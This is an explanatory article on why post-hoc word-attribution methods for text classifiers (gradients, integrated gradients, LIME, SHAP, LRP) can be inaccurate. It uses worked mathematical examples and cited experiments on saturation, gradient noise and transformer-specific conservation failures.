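# Why post-hoc feature attribution for text classifiers can be inaccurate

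## Word-level explanations of a text classifier and what would make them accurate

Post-hoc feature attribution techniques explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model after it has been trained. A text classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as "positive review" or "toxic comment", to a piece of writing. An attribution method takes a text and the label the classifier gave it, and estimates how much each word contributed to that label. The estimate for each word is a number called its attribution. Software usually shows these numbers as colored highlights over the text.

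Developers use the highlights mainly to check whether a classifier has learned what they intended. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, the explanation gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a simple clue that predicts the label in the training data but probably nowhere else.

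Different methods, however, can highlight different words in the same text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one movie-review sentence and a classifier built on Google's language model BERT. One method ranked the token "eastwood" highest, two ranked it lowest, and the fourth ranked it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier associated a particular name with one of the labels would have learned little from these rankings. If all four methods measure the same thing, at least two of them are wrong, but they may measure different things.

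### How a text classifier turns words into a label

A neural text classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token. Many layers of arithmetic combine the embeddings into a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. Finally, the model converts the logit into a probability. Two-class models like those of Bastings and colleagues do this with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the logit.

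The sigmoid function that converts the logit to a probability is nonlinear. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds only another 0.10. A word that always adds two points to the logit can therefore have a large or small effect on the probability, depending on what the other words contribute. Anyone who computes an attribution has to choose whether to explain the logit or the probability.

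People call such a model a "black box" in two senses. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term both for models whose calculations are too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models. Pedreschi (2018) makes the same distinction in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. A model can be a black box in only one of these senses. Anyone can download BERT and inspect every number in it, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it made a prediction. A company's classifier may be quite simple, but an outsider can only send it text and look at the output.

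The choice of method depends partly on whether the model's internals are accessible. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, calls a method "white-box" if it needs the model's internals and "black-box" if it needs only inputs and outputs. Of the seven methods defined below, gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation need the internals. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP can work with only inputs and outputs.

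### Scores from gradients

In the formulas, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the embeddings of the $n$ tokens, $x$ is all of them together, and $f(x)$ is the logit of the class that the method explains.

Gradient saliency scores a token by how fast the output changes when its embedding moves very slightly. The basic quantity is the gradient

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x),$$

a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding. It takes one forward pass (the ordinary computation of the output) and one backward pass, and it requires access to the model's weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the idea from computer vision. Their justification was a first-order Taylor expansion: close to the actual input, a complicated function looks like a linear one, and the gradient supplies the coefficients of that linear function.

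As *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) points out, a reader wants one number per word. The gradient for each word is a vector with hundreds of entries, and researchers have reduced it to one number in at least four ways. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm is the vector's length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The mean averages the entries, keeping their signs. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the word's embedding and sums the results.

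The choice of how to reduce a token's gradient to a single score can change the ranking of the words. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the gradient is (3, −4) for token A and (6, 0) for token B. The L1 norm ranks A first, 7 against 6, while the L2 norm ranks B first, 6 against 5. The mean gives A a score of −0.5 and B a score of 3. Neither norm can be negative, so neither can separate a word that supports the label from a word that counts against it. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding has a sign, but it depends on the embedding as well as the gradient. Token A scores 2 with an embedding of (2, 1) and −5 with an embedding of (1, 2).

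The dot-product version has its own name, gradient times input:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i.$$

Gradient times input requires the same computation and model access as the plain gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) observe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the formula implicitly compares the input with a reference of all zeros. It estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant as it shrank.

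That assumption often fails, and Li and colleagues already reported a case in which plain gradients were misleading. They trained three recurrent networks, which read a sentence token by token, to classify the sentiment of movie reviews. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network's gradients were large only for the second clause. Yet the network correctly labeled the whole sentence very negative, and it confidently labeled the second clause alone positive. It must therefore have used the first clause, even though the gradients there were small. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives may be only a rough guide to a word's contribution in a highly nonlinear model.

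Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, replaces the single gradient with an average. The user picks a baseline $b$, an input that stands for absent information, such as all-zero embeddings or a row of mask tokens. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradients it meets on the way:

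$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum over all tokens to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the gradient along the path gives the total change in output, and each token's score is its share of that change. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over steps, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

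### Scores from removing words and from passing the output back

Leave-one-out is the simplest method of all. It removes one token and records the change in the output:

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this kind of erasure to neural language models. A text of $n$ tokens takes $n+1$ forward passes, as Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, count them, and queries suffice if "removing" means deleting the token or masking it. Setting its embedding to zero, a common variant, requires access to the inside of the model.

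LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many words at once and at random. It makes a large number of damaged copies of the text, asks the classifier for its output on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i.$$

Here $z$ is a damaged copy, and $z'_i$ is 1 if word $i$ remains and 0 if it has been removed. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many words may have a nonzero coefficient. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. LIME only needs to query the classifier, but it needs many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 samples for one explanation.

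SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the tokens as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text in some order, and noting how much the output changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

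$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all tokens, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$ in a random order. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, about a million of them for a text of 20 tokens, so practical versions use only a sample of the subsets. Kernel SHAP is the best-known version that only needs to query the model. It fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derived its weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. LIME's weights are chosen by judgment, and its coefficients generally aren't Shapley values.

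Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. The proof takes $v$ as given, but defining $v$ requires choosing what the model receives in place of a missing word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical survey of these methods, that this choice is often the most consequential.

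Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backward. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) describes the principle: each unit in the network hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed in the forward pass. A common form of the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k,$$

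where $a_j$ is the value of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by something close to zero. The relevance of a word is the sum over the numbers in its embedding, as in *FIND* (2020), which used this rule to debug text classifiers. LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but it needs full access to the network and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

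Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models, made that last requirement harder to meet. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer versions of LRP did not redistribute relevance through one of the two main components of each layer. Newer versions cover the whole network, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which is close to gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey note that the rule above reduces to gradient times input in a network that has no constant terms and is built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

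### Faithfulness and plausibility

These scores are accurate to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Researchers had often conflated the two.

An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking readers which words they would rely on, then presenting their answer as the explanation, would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model. So if a method highlights "the" and "a" as the words a sentiment classifier relied on, the method may be wrong, or the classifier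 may really have learned to use those words.

An explanation that helps users may still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier made its predictions. Such highlights do harm when someone believes they show why the model made a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it.

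Their definition is intuitive, but there is no agreed formal version of it. One dispute is over what the "reasoning process" is. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same attributions, however differently they compute it. Lyu and colleagues reject this as a condition of faithfulness. They point out that two sorting programs can return identical lists by entirely different procedures, and that it would be odd to insist on one explanation for both. A developer who wants to know how the classifier will respond to other texts can accept the requirement, since only the outputs matter for that purpose, but someone who wants to know how the network arrived at its answer has reason to reject it.

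Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is useful. An explanation is shorter than the model it explains, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They call for a graded measure, which could show that a method is faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of input but not for others.

### Three questions behind one score

Part of the disagreement between methods has a simpler source. A reader who sees a score of 0.5 on the word "superb" may take it as the answer to any of three questions:

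- How sensitive is the output to a tiny change in the word's embedding?
- What happens to the output if the word is removed?
- What share of the output does the word deserve?

Sensitivity and share differ even in their units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, notes that a sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, while a share is an amount of output. Its example is the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point where both inputs are zero. The output there is 1, and it all comes from the cosine term, so the whole share belongs to $X_2$. But the gradient is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so someone who read it as a share would wrongly credit the output to $X_1$.

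Removal is also a separate question for text, because tokens are discrete. A writer can delete or replace "superb" but cannot change it by a tiny amount. Deletion tests, which check a method by removing the words it ranks highest, therefore address removal. Causal effects defined by edited texts do too, although an edit may replace a word with another instead of only deleting it.

### Two redundant words of praise

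A small case, adapted from one that Shrikumar and colleagues used, keeps the three questions apart. A review contains two words of praise, "superb" and "wonderful". Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the classifier's output be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

One word of praise is enough for the full score, and a second adds nothing. Both words are present, so the output is 1.

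Removing both words lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient and leave-one-out both give each word a score of zero. The gradient is zero because $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, where the function is flat, so a tiny change in either input does not change the output. Leave-one-out gives zero because the remaining word keeps the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 if the baseline is the text without either word. Both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, and each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because the first word added raises the output by 1, the second adds nothing, and each word comes first in half of the orders.

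| Method | Score of each word | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0 | Effect of a tiny change in one word |
| Gradient times input | 0 | The same effect, extended in a straight line to zero |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | Effect of removing one word while the other stays |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | Share of the rise from baseline to input along a straight path |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | Average effect over both orders of adding the words |
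| LIME | Between 0 and 0.5 | Slope of a linear fit to copies with words missing |
| LRP | 0 or 0.5 | Share that the rule passes back through the network |

LIME's score depends on how much weight the fit gives to the copy with both words missing, the only one on which the output drops. If all four copies get equal weight, the score is 0.5. If that copy gets almost no weight because it resembles the original least, the score is close to 0.

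LRP's score depends on how the network computes the function. Shrikumar and colleagues drew the function as a network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. The ReLU unit is at zero for this input, so it receives no relevance to pass on, and both words score 0. A network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has the same outputs for these inputs, but the rule given earlier assigns 0.5 to each word. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this behavior, while Lyu and colleagues would permit it.

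Shrikumar and colleagues present the zeros as a failure of gradients and of single removals, which is fair if the aim is to find the words behind the output. A developer who concluded from the zeros that praise has no effect on the classifier would be badly wrong. But the zeros are correct as measurements of what happens when one of the words is slightly changed or deleted, because the output stays at 1. The scores of 0.5 are just as easy to misread. Someone who took them for removal effects would expect deleting "superb" to halve the output, when in fact the output would not change.

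Even the question about shares has more than one defensible answer. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum, while the Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these results is "somewhat subjective". The shares also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take the product $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1. Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ differs from that baseline.

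The linearity assumption underlies all of these cases. Jacovi and Goldberg, who describe it without endorsing it, define it as the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Where it holds, the questions about removal and shares have the same answer. If the output were $x_1 + x_2$, every method in the table would give each word a score of 1, with suitable settings for LIME. Redundant words break the assumption, and so does a word like "not", whose effect depends on what follows it. When the assumption fails, no list of one number per word can answer every question a reader might have.

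An attribution score can also be a wrong estimate of the quantity it is meant to measure. Take a single input with $f(x) = \min(1, x)$ and $x = 2$, a variant of the case that Sundararajan and colleagues use against gradients. The function is flat at 2, so gradient times input is 0. This score is supposed to estimate the effect of reducing $x$ to zero, but the true effect is 1. The estimate fails because the gradient at 2 doesn't reflect the slope at lower values of $x$. The error can't come from dividing credit between words or from ambiguity about what removal means, because there is only one input and removing it means setting it to zero.

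## Mathematical analysis of gradients: where the noise comes from

Researchers often describe gradient-based attributions as "noisy". The noise comes from the model, whose output can have sharply different slopes at almost identical inputs. The calculation adds no randomness and, apart from rounding, gives the exact slope at the given input. Removing a word moves the input much further than the tiny distance over which such a slope holds, so the slope may be a poor guide to the effect of removal.

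A function of one variable shows the problem:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x).$$

The function rises overall, with ripples that never add or subtract more than 0.1 but are steep enough to change the gradient substantially. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ increases $f$ by about 0.97, but the slope at $x = 1$ is about 5.8, so gradient times input overestimates the change by a factor of six. At $x = 1.06$ the slope is about −3.6, so gradient times input gives −3.8, even though $f$ increases by 1.10 from $x = 0$.

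Averaging can remove this kind of noise. If one adds Gaussian noise of width (standard deviation) $\sigma$ to $x$ many times and averages the slopes, the expected result is

$$1 + 5\,e^{-1250\sigma^2}\cos(50x).$$

At $x = 1$, averaging the slope over noise of width 0.1 gives 1.00, the slope of the underlying trend. Noise of width 0.01 gives 5.3, only slightly better than the 5.8 without averaging, because the ripples repeat every 0.13 and such narrow noise mostly samples the same steep stretch of a single ripple.

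It is a separate question whether trained text classifiers have such ripples, and what causes them. Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly after studying image classifiers. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that people had built new attribution methods on these hypotheses without rigorously testing whether the hypotheses were true.

### Shattered gradients

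One proposed cause is the depth of the network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within a small region of inputs, every unit stays on or off, so the gradient is constant. When the input crosses into another region, a unit switches and the gradient jumps.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how these jumps build up with depth. The experiment used untrained networks with random weights, one input number, one output number, and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. It measured the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighboring inputs had similar gradients, and the plot of gradient against input resembled a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

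They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$ in a plain network, where $L$ is the number of layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is on. A typical input turns on half of the units in each layer, and for a typical pair of inputs, a quarter of the units are on for both. So half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, and each extra layer halves the share of contributing paths that the two inputs have in common. With ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

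Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. With these connections and a standard form of normalization, the correlation in a network of $L$ layers falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues' model predicts a correlation of 0.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 0.1 if $\beta$ is 1.

This makes shattering a weaker explanation for BERT than for the plain networks in the theorem. Transformers have skip connections around every component, and standard BERT has only 12 layers. It also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so its gradient doesn't jump, though it can still change quickly. The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

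### Gradients on features that do not matter

Kim and colleagues proposed instead that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU unit passes on any positive value, whether or not it helps with the task, and the gradient then flows back to the feature that produced that value. To test this, they replaced a 10 × 10 corner of every training image with random pixels and trained a classifier on the result. The corner carried no information about the label, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the gradients there were not zero.

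This experiment shows that the network responds to something it should disregard, which is a fact about the classifier and not an error in the attribution. If slightly changing the corner slightly changes the output, then a nonzero gradient describes the network correctly, so Kim and colleagues go too far in taking the result as evidence that gradients can be "untruthful". They have stronger evidence from blanking out parts of the network's intermediate layers for 100 images. Blanking the parts that corresponded to the object affected the output much more than blanking the background, although the background was also present in those layers. So a feature can pass through many layers, and receive a gradient, without having much effect on the decision.

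Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that gradients can also highlight parts of an input that carry no information about its class. They made images with two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other held a fixed pattern that was the same for every class. Gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. They call this feature leakage, since the gradient highlights where the digit appears in other images as well as where it is in this one. They proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, for a network with one extremely wide hidden layer. Text has a similar structure, because an opinion word can appear anywhere in a review, but they tested only images.

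For text classifiers, the most relevant analysis concerns directions in which the data never vary. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) studied a sentiment classifier that represented each movie review with 500 words and 64 numbers per word, or 32,000 numbers. About 6,000 directions accounted for practically all of the variation among the reviews. The other directions were practically unused, some of them because of the padding that fills out short reviews. Training has almost no influence on how a network responds to changes in an unused direction, because the training examples don't differ in that direction. That part of the gradient is therefore mostly left over from the random starting weights.

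Melamed and Caruana concluded from this that the leftover part of the gradient can be large, and that it differs almost completely between two networks trained on the same data from different random starts. For two-layer networks, they proved that the cosine similarity between the leftover parts is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of unused directions. With 26,000 unused directions, $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ is about 0.006.

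The leftover part of the gradient is irrelevant to real edits. If the original and edited texts both lie in the space that the data occupy, so does their difference, and the dot product of that difference with the leftover part is zero. But the norm of the gradient includes the leftover part, so a word can get a high score for reasons unrelated to any text a person could write. In Melamed and Caruana's example, a negative review, the ten words with the largest gradients were neutral. When they discarded words with very large gradients and chose those on which retrained networks agreed, they got phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". This is weak evidence, because it is only one example and sensible-looking phrases show plausibility, not faithfulness. Bastings and colleagues, by contrast, found that plain gradient norms locate planted clues well in BERT.

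### Saturation

Gradients can also be too small, as in the flat part of $\min(1, x)$ discussed earlier. Researchers call this flattening saturation, and its effects depend on where in the model it happens.

Saturation at the final sigmoid function is harmless to the ranking of words. If $p$ is the probability and $f$ the logit, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

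The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every word, and it falls from 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 to about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. A confident prediction therefore has much smaller scores, but the ranking of the words doesn't change. The small scores matter only when comparing different texts or applying a fixed cutoff, and computing gradients of the logit instead of the probability avoids the problem. With three or more classes, the words no longer share one factor, because the gradient of one class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes.

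Saturation inside the network is more serious, because it can affect one word and not another. Suppose the logit is

$$f(a, b) = \min(1, 2a) + 0.3b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if "superb" and "pleasant" are present. With both present, the gradient is 0 for "superb" and 0.3 for "pleasant". But removing "superb" lowers the output by 1, and removing "pleasant" lowers it by 0.3. The gradient reverses the order. Unlike the zeros for the two redundant words of praise, this zero is wrong even about a single removal.

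Averaging gradients over noisy inputs smooths out ripples but does not fix saturation. Adding noise of width 0.1 to $a$ leaves the average gradient at practically zero, because the function is flat until $a$ falls to 0.5. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does better, giving "superb" a score of 1 and "pleasant" a score of 0.3, which match the effects of removing each word.

### Attention and LayerNorm

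Two transformer components cause additional problems. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) found them by testing each part of the network for conservation, which is completeness applied to a single component. The scores at a component's input should have the same total as the scores at its output. For gradient times input, the score of a vector $x_i$ anywhere in the network is $R(x_i) = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.

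The first problem component is the attention head, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. It computes each output as a weighted average, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from matching scores $q_{ij}$, and the head computes these from the tokens themselves. The softmax function turns the matching scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Assuming that the inputs and the matching scores average zero, Ali and colleagues derived

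$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Here $x'_j$ is the token at the position the head is updating, and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors under the weights for position $j$. Conservation fails whenever the last term is not zero. Since the matching scores are computed from the token vectors, the two are likely correlated. The final attributions therefore overweight some heads and underweight others.

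The error arises because a token affects an attention head's output in two ways, through its content and through the attention weights. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar error with arithmetic. If a model multiplies $4X$ by $5X$ and $X = 3$, the result is $12 \times 15 = 180$, and setting $X$ to zero would lower it by 180. But the slope at $X = 3$ is 120, so gradient times input gives $3 \times 120 = 360$, because it counts the full effect of $X$ once through each factor.

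The second component is LayerNorm, which rescales a set of numbers so that they have a mean of zero and a variance of about one:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The conservation equation of Ali and colleagues can be written as

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i).$$

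If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, the scores at the input add up to only about a hundred-thousandth of the total at the output. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. It happens because LayerNorm cancels changes of scale, so halving all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient times input extrapolates from this kind of change.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 1, −1, −1), which already have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model's output is the first normalized number. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the output is 1. Gradient times input gives the four inputs scores of 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0, which add up to 0 although the output is 1. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative scores must cancel.

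Ali and colleagues address this by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator as constants when computing the gradient. In the example, the scores become 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The change takes a few lines of code and usually makes the computation slightly faster. It is equivalent to using LRP with suitable rules for the two components.

Scores with the right total can still be divided wrongly among the words, so Ali and colleagues also tested the rankings. In one test they started with a text of "unknown" tokens and restored the real words, highest score first. A good ranking should quickly bring back the probability of the correct class. In the other test they replaced words with "unknown" tokens, smallest absolute score first, and measured how far the logits moved. These are their results for two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 (single sentences)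 and IMDB (full reviews):

| Ranking | Restoring, SST-2 (higher is better) | Restoring, IMDB | Removing, SST-2 (lower is better) | Removing, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| LayerNorm constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

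Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm correction. Correcting attention alone helped less and made one of the IMDB results slightly worse. The combined correction beat plain gradient times input in both tests on all seven text datasets. But the uncorrected scores were still far better than random, so the broken conservation had not destroyed most of the information in the ranking. The results of both tests also depend on how the classifier handles texts full of "unknown" tokens, which is a problem for deletion tests in general.

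### Self-repair in the softmax function

Treating attention weights as constants discards whatever a word contributes by changing where the attention goes. Edin and colleagues wanted to keep that contribution but found that ordinary gradients often underestimate it.

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens, which supply the values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing the first token's matching score makes softmax shift its weight to the second token, which supplies the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The first two tokens are redundant, like the two words of praise in the earlier example, but here the redundancy is inside the network.

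The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $a_j$ be the matching score of token $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax function, and $g_j$ the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k \neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all the tokens with substantial weights have the same $g$, the differences are zero and the gradient almost vanishes, even if the head as a whole has a large effect on the output. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on their cutoffs for what counts as self-repair.

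Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the gradient computation. It holds the LayerNorm denominator constant, as Ali and colleagues do. It divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which corrects the 360 in the arithmetic example to 180. Finally, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises the smallest weight to about 0.07. The third token, which supplies a different value, then counts for more in the formula, so the gradient no longer vanishes.

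Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families. They used six datasets, including movie reviews, tweets and hate speech. Their measures included comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-scoring words (higher is better), and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those words (lower is better). On movie reviews with the smallest LLaMA model, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.71, compared with 0.34 for gradient times input and 0.28 for integrated gradients. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored 0.69 and beat GIM in several other settings.

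The correction for self-repair contributed the least to these results. Removing it lowered comprehensiveness for the small LLaMA model on movie reviews from 0.71 to 0.68, while removing the LayerNorm correction lowered it to 0.63 and removing the division by two lowered it to 0.62. For the smaller Qwen model, removing the self-repair correction improved both measures on four of the six datasets. Self-repair is common, but correcting for it adds little to the accuracy of word scores, at least as these tests measure it.

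As with the redundant words, the right attribution score depends on the question, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge. If a change to the text would affect several matching scores together, the attribution should reflect their joint effect. If it would affect only one, the small ordinary gradient is correct. GIM assumes that a change always affects all of them, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive.

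### Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, applies this idea to real networks by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting attributions. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) explains why the amount of noise is hard to choose. With too little noise, nearly all the samples stay in the region where the network is linear, so they have the same gradient and averaging achieves nothing. With too much, the samples no longer carry much information about the original input.

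Goh and colleagues' experiments with a method closely related to SmoothGrad fit this account. They overwrote the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 images with random pixels and measured the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. For the image classifier DenseNet121, noise of width 0.0001 gave 23.45, a width of 0.5 gave 21.25, and a width of 2 gave 23.54. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave 23.63. Choosing the width separately for each image lowered the result to 19.55, but this overstates the method's performance because Goh and colleagues chose each width to minimize the measure they reported.

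The right noise width for images is a poor guide to the right width for text, where the distances between embeddings are different. Adding noise also moves a word's embedding to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Shah and colleagues note that even on images, several methods designed to fix noise or saturation do worse than plain gradients on basic sanity checks.

### Integrated gradients along paths near real words

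Integrated gradients also averages gradients, but along a path from the baseline to the input. In the ripple example it gives exactly 0.97, the true change from 0 to 1, because the slopes of the ripples cancel. The result depends partly on how the model behaves near a distant baseline, and some of the impossibility proofs in the next section rely on this. For text, the straight path from a baseline embedding to a word's embedding also passes mostly through points that don't correspond to any word. Training doesn't include such points, so the model's gradients there may have little to do with how it processes real text.

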